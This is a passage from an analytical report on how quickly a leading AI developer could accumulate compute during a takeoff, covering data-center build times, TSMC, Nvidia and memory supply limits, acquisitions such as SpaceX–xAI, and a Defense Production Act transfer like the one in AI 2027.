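Scheduling looks more promising. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene seemed complete from the outside in March 2026 but probably didn't start running until late May. Oracle took about three months to fill Building 1 with chips, while xAI began training 19 days after its first rack arrived. xAI may have started before all its chips were installed, so the two figures are not quite comparable. With better coordination and more money for night shifts and spare parts, a builder might save two or three months per building.

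To make a large difference, robots would have to do much of what 7,000 electricians and other workers do at Abilene, such as pulling cables and fitting pipes. Even if AI quickly worked out how to control such robots, factories would need time to make thousands of them, so robots seem unlikely to speed up a site that has to open within a year.

AI might cut the time it takes to get the first compute running on bare land from 16 months to about a year. It could save less time in an existing building, where xAI had already removed most of the delay.

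### What a new site could deliver

The next table assumes that a takeoff starts in January 2027 and the leader begins work on a site at once. It applies the construction record of Memphis and Abilene to newer chips, assuming 2,200 H100e per megawatt, Epoch AI's projection for Microsoft's Abilene site with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The lower end of each range of shares again assumes that world compute grows 3x a year, and the upper end assumes 2.6x.

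| Time since work began | Existing building, as in Memphis | Share of world compute | Bare land, as at Abilene | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | up to 140 MW, 0.3 million H100e | up to 0.5% | none | 0% |
| 12 months | 240–280 MW, 0.5–0.6 million H100e | 0.4–0.6% | none | 0% |
| 24 months | 1,500 MW, 3.4 million H100e | 0.8–1.2% | 410 MW, 0.9 million H100e | 0.2–0.3% |

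The 24-month figure for Memphis uses Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 in February 2027. Even if AI and unlimited money helped the leader bring a full gigawatt online in twelve months, slightly faster than any site in Epoch AI's records, that gigawatt would give it only 1.5% to 2% of world compute. If power shortages slowed the growth of world compute, each site would make up a larger share of the total.

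A leader would build several sites at the same time. Ten sites that each matched Colossus 2 would give it 4% to 6% of world compute after a year and 8% to 12% after two. They would need about 15 GW of IT power, nearly as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have now. The leader would have to find ten huge empty buildings with access to gas, and get turbines and construction crews for all of them at once.

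Sites begun before the takeoff would help more, but they would not quickly give a developer a dominant share either. The whole $500 billion Stargate project is supposed to have room for about 20 million H100e. If it were finished at the end of 2028, that would be 5% to 7% of world compute.

A leader short of power could also replace the chips in data centers it already uses. Colossus 1 gets about 800 H100e from each megawatt. With replacement chips that provided 2,200 per megawatt, the same 340 megawatts would support about 750,000 H100e instead of 276,000. That gain is about what a new Memphis-style site would deliver in its first year. xAI would have to change the cooling again, but it has already done that once without closing the site. The leader would then be limited mainly by how many new chips it could get.

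## Getting chips: allocation at Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

Every site a leader builds or refits needs new AI chips, and by late 2026 chip makers had promised nearly all their output for the following year. A chip takes nine months or more to get from blank wafer to running server, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full production. A leader that began ordering at the start of a takeoff would therefore gain little in the first year. In the second year, it might get between 27% and 44% of the compute added worldwide if its suppliers favored it. That would raise its share of world compute from 11% to between 20% and 31%.

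### From wafer to server

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the processors for nearly all advanced AI chips outside China. It prints circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one AI chip. TSMC does most of this packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS. Manufacturers such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers and racks.

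| Step | Typical time to make a batch | Time to add capacity | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–4 months | 3–5 years for a new factory | very short |
| HBM (made in parallel) | about 6 months | 2 years or more for a new factory | very short |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | 7–9 months for equipment | short |
| Server assembly and installation | 2–3 months | months | rarely the main limit |

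Processor wafers were probably the tightest bottleneck. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometer process (N3) at about the same time. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space. In October it told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

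Memory makers also lack cleanroom space, and HBM uses a lot of it. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the newest type takes nearly four times as many. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, the memory saved would equal almost 80% of the HBM that AI chips needed in 2026. But the wafers used to make that memory would yield only a quarter to a third as much HBM, enough to raise HBM supply by 20% to 27%.

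Packaging capacity is easier to expand. SemiAnalysis thought in March that the shortage was easing, but in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Packaging was still in short supply in September (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026).

TSMC's packaging capacity should grow by half or more in 2027, from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 (AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026)) to at least 200,000. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports the second figure, which is market talk, and gives an equipment lead time of seven to nine months. Customers can also get packaging from Intel or Amkor. But more packaging only helps a leader that can get processors and memory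 to put in the packages.

### Why supply can't jump within a year

Wei told investors in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring to full output (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). The N3 factories that will open during a takeoff in 2027 or 2028 are therefore ones that TSMC has already begun or planned:

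- Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: third quarter of 2027
- a second new factory in Tainan: first half of 2028
- Japan: 2028

In April, TSMC scheduled the Arizona factory for the second half of 2027. In October, it moved the date to the third quarter of that year, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Although almost every AI company in the world was asking for more chips, TSMC had brought the April date forward by a few months at most.

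Adding machines to an existing factory takes about two years. Epoch AI puts delivery of the main equipment at 12 to 18 months, and TSMC then has to install and tune it. The hardest machines to get are for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, works out how many machines the world needs:

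- A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 memory wafers.
- Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. Including the other wafers, a gigawatt takes about 2 million passes.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to roughly 590,000 passes a year.

It takes about 3.5 ASML machines to produce one gigawatt of chips per year. ASML could make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Even if chip makers used all 70 of the 2026 machines for AI, they could raise world output by only about 20 GW a year once the machines were installed and running.

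Buyers have an obvious reason to pay for faster expansion, since three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion and a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel says that giving $10 billion to Carl Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, would change Zeiss's plans. But a buyer would have to do the same with every other company in the supply chain, and he didn't expect anyone to in the next few years. A takeoff could make a leader willing to pay, but the new mirrors and machines would still arrive years later.

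AI could help TSMC get more chips from its existing machines, for example by finding the causes of defects sooner. But TSMC already runs its N3 lines past their nominal capacity, so large gains seem unlikely. Only a 10% increase in supply would be worth billions of dollars to TSMC, but it would still be a small increase, and customers with existing orders would have a claim on the extra chips.

Building its own factory would take a developer at least as long. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip-making project called Terafab, and TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing a partnership. Wei, who had earlier warned newcomers that there were "no shortcuts", insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory.

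### Where the threefold growth comes from

If new factories take so long, it may seem odd that world compute has roughly tripled each year. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a post from the summer of 2026, explains it as the product of three factors:

- 1.4 from better chips
- 1.2 from new factories
- 1.8 from wafers that used to go into phones, PCs and other devices

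These factors multiply to 3.02. The largest, the diversion of wafers from other uses to AI, will run out. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI used just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. Diversion can therefore increase AI's use of N3 wafers by a factor of about 1.43 in 2027, and by a further factor of at most 1.16 after that.

The next table shows the effect of diverting wafers only from N3 while the other two factors stay the same. It starts from the 32 million H100e that came online in 2026 if world compute tripled. The last column gives the fraction of additions that a developer with 11% of world compute at the start of that year would need in order to reach half by year-end.

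| Year | AI's part of N3 | New compute, million H100e | Growth of world compute | Additions needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 32 | 3.0 times | 70% |
| 2027 | 86% | 77 | 2.6 times | 74% |
| 2028 | 100% | 150 | 2.2 times | 82% |
| 2029 | 100% | 253 | 1.9 times | 92% |

The table is probably too pessimistic for 2028 and 2029. Phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process (N2), and AI chips will follow, so AI companies can outbid phone makers there too. N2 output should double in 2027, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). But phones brought in only 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 68% for high-performance computing, which includes AI. If TSMC shifted all of its phone business to high-performance computing, that category would get a one-time increase to about 1.3 times its size.

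The 2027 estimate of 77 million H100e agrees reasonably well with Dylan Patel's forecast that the world will add about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. Each megawatt added in 2027 would support about 1,500 H100e, which is plausible for a mix of Blackwell and Rubin chips.

### How Nvidia shares out its chips

An AI developer usually can't order from TSMC directly. Nvidia reserves wafers, memory and packaging, then decides which customers get the finished chips. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026. It expected Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, to use 15% and AMD to use 11%.

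Nvidia won this position by ordering early. According to Dylan Patel, it placed orders it couldn't cancel, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. By March 2026 it had about $90 billion of long-term supply contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. If a developer tried to buy the same wafers at the start of a takeoff, Nvidia would already have reserved most of them.

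Nvidia says it treats its customers evenly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tries to "allocate fairly" and avoids sending chips to data centers that aren't ready. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It assured other buyers that it would make "every customer a top priority, with or without any equity stake".

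Nvidia's conduct suggests it also wants many customers. It owns stakes in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. In September 2025 it promised to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Dwarkesh Patel argued in his March interview with Dylan Patel that Nvidia supplies little-known neoclouds so that no single company ends up with all the compute.

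It would make commercial sense for Nvidia to spread its chips among many customers, including neoclouds. A customer that bought most of them could demand lower prices or switch to chips of its own design. Google and Amazon already make their own AI chips, and OpenAI is developing one, but neoclouds have no such alternative. Selling to neoclouds also avoids strengthening the hyperscalers that compete with Nvidia.

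However, spreading out the ownership of chips doesn't necessarily spread out their use. Neoclouds rent to whoever pays the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among their largest customers. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI would have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell chips deployed in 2026, although it bought few of them itself. To keep one developer from using most of its chips, Nvidia would have to control whom its customers rent to as well as whom it sells to.

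### How TSMC decides

TSMC has even more influence over the total, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on it. Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", but SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a kingmaker and observes that it gives AI chips priority over phone chips. Dylan Patel says TSMC would rather give scarce wafers to makers of ordinary processors than to makers of AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for ordinary processors.

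TSMC checks its customers' forecasts against the progress of data centers, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Wei said in July that every customer tells him the truth about how many chips it needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC has also sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and construction. A leader that suddenly asked for five times as many chips would have to show TSMC where it planned to put them.

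A high bid wouldn't necessarily move the leader to the front of the line either. Wei said TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive that. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Memory makers are much more willing to raise prices, and Wei said he envied one whose gross margin had reached 86%. So although a leader needs both processors and memory, one with plenty of money could outbid rivals more easily for memory.

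TSMC changes its allocations over time. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of CoWoS capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. Amazon's chip unit also got more N3 capacity in 2026. These adjustments are for the following year, and because total capacity is growing, TSMC can give one customer more without taking much away from another.

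### Anthropic buys Google's chips

Anthropic got around Nvidia by buying TPUs. In September 2025, Broadcom announced a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer. Anthropic and Google then announced a deal for up to a million TPUs. In December, Broadcom revealed that the customer was Anthropic, which had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of the million TPUs through Broadcom, in finished racks, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud. If all million are seventh-generation chips, they equal about 2.3 million H100e, or 7% of the compute added worldwide in 2026. The chips Anthropic buys are installed at sites run by Fluidstack, so it depends less on Google's own data centers.

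Anthropic was able to make the purchase because it acted before the shortage became severe. According to Dylan Patel, whose account is partly conjecture based on supply-chain data, Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, so abruptly that it had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic. Later that year, demand for Google's own models surged, and Google asked TSMC for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Some people at DeepMind reportedly thought that selling so many TPUs to a rival was insane.

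Anthropic still had to wait about a year for many of the chips. It spreads the cost over time by leasing TPUs from the company whose debt Broadcom mostly guarantees. If each chip still costs about $25,000, the price implied by the first order, that company's $35 billion of debt would buy 1.4 million seventh-generation TPUs, or about 3.3 million H100e.

The 5 GW of Broadcom chips that Anthropic wants in 2027 would be about a tenth of the capacity Dylan Patel expects the world to add that year. That is a lot for one supplier to deliver to one developer, but Anthropic arranged it well before any takeoff. Another developer could do the same only if a chip designer had spare capacity, and Google's experience in late 2025 suggests that spare capacity can disappear within months.

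### OpenAI's memory agreements

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for its Stargate data centers. The two companies would aim to produce up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, about 40% of the world's output at the time. SK Hynix said this was more than twice the industry's capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The companies had signed letters of intent, not purchase orders, and 900,000 was a target for future production. The announcement gave no price or delivery schedule. Many people nonetheless took it to mean that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's memory.

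The target is also far more than OpenAI could use. At 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, 900,000 a month would supply about 64 GW of Rubin chips a year, more than Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add in 2027. OpenAI probably added about 3 GW in 2026, which would take around 40,000 wafers a month. Even the 30 GW that Altman said OpenAI had committed to over eight years would use less than six months of production at the target rate. Later chips will need more memory, but probably not enough for OpenAI to use 900,000 wafers a month.

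A firm order on that scale would matter much more. Every advanced AI chip needs HBM, so a developer that controlled 40% of memory production could limit how many chips its rivals got, even if it had no influence over TSMC. But it would have to find processors to go with the memory or leave it unused. Samsung and SK Hynix would have good reason to refuse the order, because Nvidia and their other customers would hold it against them.

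### Would suppliers let one customer dominate?

There is a precedent at TSMC, where Apple's share of leading-edge wafers was near 100% when N3 was new, according to SemiAnalysis. It projects that Apple's share will fall below half on N2. TSMC doesn't seem worried about relying on large customers. Wei answered, "No, that's not our concern," when an analyst asked in July about the risk of relying on its five biggest.

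But Apple reserved those wafers years ahead, on a new process, while other companies stayed on older ones, so it didn't take them from anyone who was counting on them. A leader in a takeoff would be asking TSMC to break promises to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD when they all badly needed chips. TSMC says customer trust is one of the foundations of its business. It also has to fill its factories for many years after they open, so it would be taking a large risk by driving away other customers for a developer whose lead might not last.

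Nvidia would face a similar choice. A leader might offer several times the normal price, and Nvidia has been more willing than TSMC to charge what customers will pay. But if the leader succeeded, Nvidia would be left with one customer, which could design its own chips, perhaps with the help of its automated researchers. I expect Nvidia would sell the leader as much as it could without losing its other customers, and would raise prices for all of them.

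### The largest fraction one buyer could get

The table below gives a rough estimate of how much of one year's new compute a favored developer could buy or rent. It uses Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast to approximate each chip designer's share of world supply. The low figure for Nvidia is OpenAI's estimated access to Blackwell chips in 2026. The other figures are guesses, informed by how many TPUs Anthropic obtained.

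| Chip designer | Part of world supply | What one developer might get | Part of world additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60% | 25–40% | 15–24% |
| Broadcom, mainly for Google | 15% | 30–50% | 5–8% |
| AMD | 11% | 30–50% | 3–6% |
| Others, including Amazon | 14% | 30–50% | 4–7% |
| Total | 100% | | 27–44% |

The total doesn't depend much on Nvidia's share of AI chip production. If Nvidia made 80% of the world's AI chips instead of 60%, the range would be 26% to 42%. The upper end requires that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all favor the same developer, which has never happened.

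The leader also couldn't reach these levels immediately. Suppose it has 11% of world compute in January 2027 and was already due to receive 11% of that year's additions. If its suppliers found it 10% more chips, as TSMC offered Google, its share of additions would rise by only about one percentage point. TSMC could also divert wafers from phones. A quarter of the N3 wafers that phone makers used in 2026 would be enough for about 2 GW of Rubin chips, or 4.4 million H100e, if enough memory were available. Even if the leader got all of these chips, it would have only 17% of the year's additions and 15% of world compute at the end of 2027. This estimate is generous, because phone makers will have far fewer N3 wafers to give up in 2027.

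| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate: no extra chips in 2027, 27% of additions in 2028 | 11% | 20% |
| High estimate: 17% of additions in 2027, 44% in 2028 | 15% | 31% |

Orders placed before the takeoff could matter more in the first year than anything the leader did afterwards. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to get 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027, mostly under contracts they have already signed. If one of them got half of that, its share of world compute would rise from 11% to about 18% by the end of the year. If it then got 44% of the compute added in 2028, its share would reach 32%.

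In the high estimate, the leader would need about 80% of the compute added in 2028, instead of 44%, to have half of world compute at the end of that year. It could get that much only if other companies gave up chips they had already ordered.

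## Buying companies and order books, and transfer by government order

A leading developer can also get chips by buying the company that owns them, or get new equipment sooner by buying someone else's place in the queue. A friendly takeover can close in one to four months, or about a year if there is a full US merger investigation. After the deal closes, the target's customers usually keep the use of most of its chips until their leases end. A government could move much more compute by ordering rivals to hand theirs over to the leader. That might give one developer half of the world's compute within months, but the United States has never used its powers that way.

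### What comes with a data-center company

The buyer of a data-center company gets its land, buildings and power connections, and any chips it owns, but also takes on its obligations to existing customers. If a bank has rented a thousand chips until 2030, the buyer has to let the bank use them until then or pay it to give them up.

A buyer may find very little free capacity. CoreWeave reported in its 2025 listing prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from customers with committed contracts. Measured by revenue, only about 4% of CoreWeave's capacity would have been available to a buyer immediately.

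Some leases are easier to end. A rival that bought the Colossus sites could give notice in early 2027 and end Anthropic's lease by about June, which would move roughly 1.5% of world compute from one frontier developer to another.

If a leading developer bought the company it rents chips from, its compute share might not rise at all, because the share already counts rented chips. The purchase would mainly protect it from losing access to those chips and from rent increases.

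The compute that independent companies own is also limited. Outside China, owners other than the five hyperscalers have only about 19% of the world total. A developer with 11% would have at most 30% even if it bought all of this compute and removed every tenant. To get further by takeovers, it would have to buy a hyperscaler.

### SpaceX buys xAI within a month

Elon Musk announced on February 2, 2026 that SpaceX was buying xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The merger closed before the end of the month, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who analyzed SpaceX's prospectus. One of SpaceX's lawyers called the deal "fast-paced" in an interview (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026, *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*).

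The deal probably avoided US merger review. Companies normally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of a large acquisition and then wait. But Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists an exemption for deals between companies that the same person controls. Control means holding at least half of the voting shares or the right to appoint at least half of the directors. Consilium Law argues that the exemption applied if Musk controlled both companies.

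Later filings support this for SpaceX. When Tesla converted its xAI investment into SpaceX shares in March, the FTC filings named Musk as the seller, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the FTC also listed Musk as the buyer of Mesh Optical Technologies. Neither filing establishes that he controlled xAI before the merger.

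SpaceX gained nearly 4% of the world's AI compute in less than four weeks by buying xAI. But xAI's share didn't change, because SpaceX had no large stock of AI chips to add. xAI did gain a richer parent, which put $7.72 billion into AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, about three quarters of its capital spending, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI was also an expensive way to get chips. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion when it had about 620,000 H100e, or roughly $400,000 for each. New capacity built with Nvidia's GB200 costs about $41,000 per H100e, at $50 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX was also paying for xAI's models and staff and for the social network X, which would be of little use to a leader that wanted only the chips.

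OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't easily copy the deal's speed, since neither has a controlling owner with a second company full of AI chips.

### CoreWeave fails to buy Core Scientific

In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centers, for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. Core Scientific had more than 1 GW of operational capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Core Scientific shareholders dismiss $9B CoreWeave deal over valuation worries* (2025).

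CoreWeave was already a major tenant in Core Scientific's buildings and brought its own chips, so the purchase would have added little AI compute that was already running. CoreWeave expected the deal to save more than $10 billion in future rent and give it room to expand.

The deal needed approval from Core Scientific's shareholders, who voted it down on October 30, less than four months after it was announced. Core Scientific then ended the agreement, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025).

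Their main objection was the price. CoreWeave had offered a fixed 0.1235 of its shares for each Core Scientific share, so the bid lost value whenever CoreWeave's share price fell. The day before the vote, the offer was worth about $17.30 per share and Core Scientific was trading at about $20.80, based on share prices after the vote and that day's price changes. Shareholders could get about 20% more by selling on the open market.

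A leader in a takeoff might do better with an all-stock offer, because its shares would probably be rising. But the value of data centers would be rising too, and investors who foresee a shortage of compute are unlikely to sell them cheaply. Blockspace's *CoreWeave’s acquisition of Core Scientific fails as CORZ shareholders balk at price* (2025) reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, bought Core Scientific shares before the vote, apparently because it expected the deal to fail.

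CoreWeave kept its leases after losing the vote, and both companies said they would keep working together, according to StorageNewsletter's *CoreWeave Comments on Core Scientific Stockholder Vote* (2025). CoreWeave therefore lost no compute, though it lost time and would still have to pay future rent.

### How long merger review takes

Unless an exemption applies, US companies have to report to the antitrust agencies any acquisition worth more than $535.5 million, and many worth more than $133.9 million. They then have to wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer makes a cash offer directly to shareholders, unless the agencies end the wait early. A cash offer has to stay open for at least 20 business days, so a leading AI developer could take over a willing public company in a little over a month if the agencies didn't object.

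If the agencies want a closer look, they issue a "second request" for documents. The companies usually can't close the deal until 30 days after they have supplied everything, and supplying it can take months. These investigations have recently lasted about a year on average from the announcement of the deal. To stop a deal after that, the agencies have to ask a court for an injunction, and the lawsuit can add several more months.

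| Deal | Announced | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | February 2026 | completed, probably exempt from review | under 1 month |
| CoreWeave and Core Scientific | July 2025 | shareholders refused in October 2025 | under 4 months |
| Nvidia and Arm | September 2020 | abandoned in February 2022 after the FTC sued | 17 months |
| Microsoft and Activision Blizzard | January 2022 | completed in October 2023 after the FTC sued | 21 months |

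A leader that tried to buy a large neocloud would likely face a second request, especially if rivals rented from the same company. Chambers notes that the agencies' current guidelines cover purchases of suppliers as well as competitors, and also address repeated acquisitions by the same company.

Splitting up the purchases to avoid review would hardly help. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $133.9 million buys less than 3 megawatts. A leader buying GB200s would need about 150 such purchases to get 1% of world compute at the end of 2026.

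A leader might also close a deal without waiting for the review to finish. The fine is at most $54,540 a day, or about $10 million for six months, which is far less than the compute could earn. But the agencies could also ask a court for other remedies, possibly including undoing the deal. It would be safer to rent the target's free capacity under an ordinary contract during the review.

### Anthropic takes over OnePWR's orders

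A leader can save time by buying a company's orders instead of the whole company. In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators that OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had on order from Caterpillar. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays the details from the Financial Times, which got them from one person familiar with the deal.

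OnePWR had placed the orders about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but then took over the orders, along with the engineering and construction work needed to install the machines. It didn't buy OnePWR or hire its staff.

The main benefit was a place in the queue. The normal wait is six years, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) says Anthropic should get its generators within the next two years, so some may not arrive until the autumn of 2028. Even that is too slow for a takeoff that lasts a year, unless some of the machines come early.

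If a fifth to a third of the power goes to cooling and other building systems, 1.7 GW leaves about 1.1 to 1.4 GW for computing equipment. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, that would support 2.5 to 3.1 million H100e, or about 0.6% to 1.1% of world compute at the end of 2028. Both figures would be lower if Anthropic kept some generators as spares.

The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, about 4% of the price of a complete AI data center. A leader could therefore pay twice as much for someone else's generators without adding much to the cost of its compute. In a takeoff, it could look for other companies like OnePWR that have valuable orders but too little cash to complete them.

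Orders for chips would be harder to take over than orders for generators, because Nvidia cares a great deal about which companies get its chips, while Caterpillar has little reason to care who runs its generators. A neocloud that tried to pass its whole allocation to the leader might get fewer chips the next year. It could more easily keep the chips in its own name and rent them to the leader.

### The government transfer in AI 2027

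*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes a much larger transfer. In one of its two endings, a company called OpenBrain leads the field with 20% of the world's AI compute, including what it gets from a cloud partner. In November 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. The government has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share rises to 50%.

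The transfer depends on the rivals' cooperation. Their leaders accept token payments for the compute and don't sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. In the scenario, the US has 70% of world compute, but OpenBrain can't easily use the remaining 20 percentage points because those chips are in small clusters, run critical applications, or are too hard to gather and secure. AI 2027 presents this ending as a forecast of how people might muddle through, not as a recommendation.

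If OpenAI had taken over all the compute used by the other four of the five largest frontier developers in December 2025, it would have had about 38% of the world total. By the end of 2027, a similar transfer could give one developer at least half. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to get 40% to 50% of that year's new compute. If they do, they will together have about 34% to 41% of the world total, and adding Google DeepMind and Meta at their 2025 shares brings this to 50% to 57%.

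The government would also have to give orders to the cloud companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and so can't sell them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would have to rent those chips to the leader instead, and someone would have to keep paying for them.

The leader would also need time to start using the chips. SpaceX and Anthropic took about a month to arrange the handover of Colossus 1, even though both were willing. The transfer in the scenario would involve more than a hundred times as much compute. The leader would have to adapt its software to several kinds of chip and secure every site before putting its best model there. It could work on many sites at once, but the work seems more likely to take a few months than a few weeks.

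### What the Defense Production Act allows

Under the Act, the president can make companies put government orders first and can decide who gets scarce materials (The Daily Brief, 2026). The military places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year under the first power. The second power, called allocation, also covers services and facilities, which could plausibly include data centers. An order must serve national defense, which the law defines broadly.

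The Act also protects companies from having to pay damages if they break a contract because they obeyed an order. A cloud provider could therefore evict a tenant on the government's instructions without owing the tenant compensation for the broken lease.

Priority orders could help a leader get new chips. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are outside US jurisdiction, but Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon are American companies. If the government declared the leader's data centers a defense project and gave their chip orders priority, the leader might get much more than the 44% of new compute that even very favorable suppliers would give it. It would still need about 70% of new compute for a whole year to reach half of world compute. Taking over chips that are already running would be faster but would probably require allocation.

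### How fast the Act has worked

The Act can work within hours when the goods already exist. During California's energy crisis, natural gas suppliers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility close to bankruptcy, because they feared it couldn't pay. President Clinton ordered them on January 19, 2001 to keep selling, and President Bush extended the order until February 7. This is a useful precedent for a leading AI developer because the government made private companies supply another private company.

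Government orders take longer to fill when the goods still have to be made. On March 27, 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to get ventilators from General Motors. The government signed a contract for 30,000 of them on April 8, and GM and its partner Ventec finished the order around the end of August, five months after the president's order. The companies were already working together when Trump invoked the Act, so it's unclear how much time it saved.

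The government could redirect chips already running in a data center without waiting for a factory to make them, so they are more like the gas than the ventilators. But gas suppliers only had to continue an existing service, while moving compute would mean shutting down work that companies wanted to continue.

The government has used the Act on AI companies only to get information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used it to make developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. ExoBrain, a weekly AI newsletter, reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic because the company wouldn't remove safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about the terms for using Anthropic's models and didn't involve its chips.

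No president has used the Defense Production Act to take computers already in use at one AI company and give them to a competitor. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A forced sale like the one in *AI 2027* would therefore have to rely on the Act's allocation power, and the rival could bring a serious legal challenge.

Courts can act quickly in such a case. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Truman relied on his general powers as president, while a president using the Defense Production Act could cite a law. Still, a rival could ask a judge to suspend the order within days. The scenario therefore has good reason to make the rivals agree first.

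### How governments could hold a leader back

Governments might instead try to stop one developer from getting too much compute. Merger review gives them a fairly quick way to block takeovers, but a leader that grows by signing leases and buying new chips generally doesn't have to report those deals. US agencies could sue it for monopolization, though that takes years. The FTC's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp took more than four years to reach a ruling. Meta won in November 2025, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. The government won its search monopoly case against Google, but the first ruling came nearly four years after it sued.

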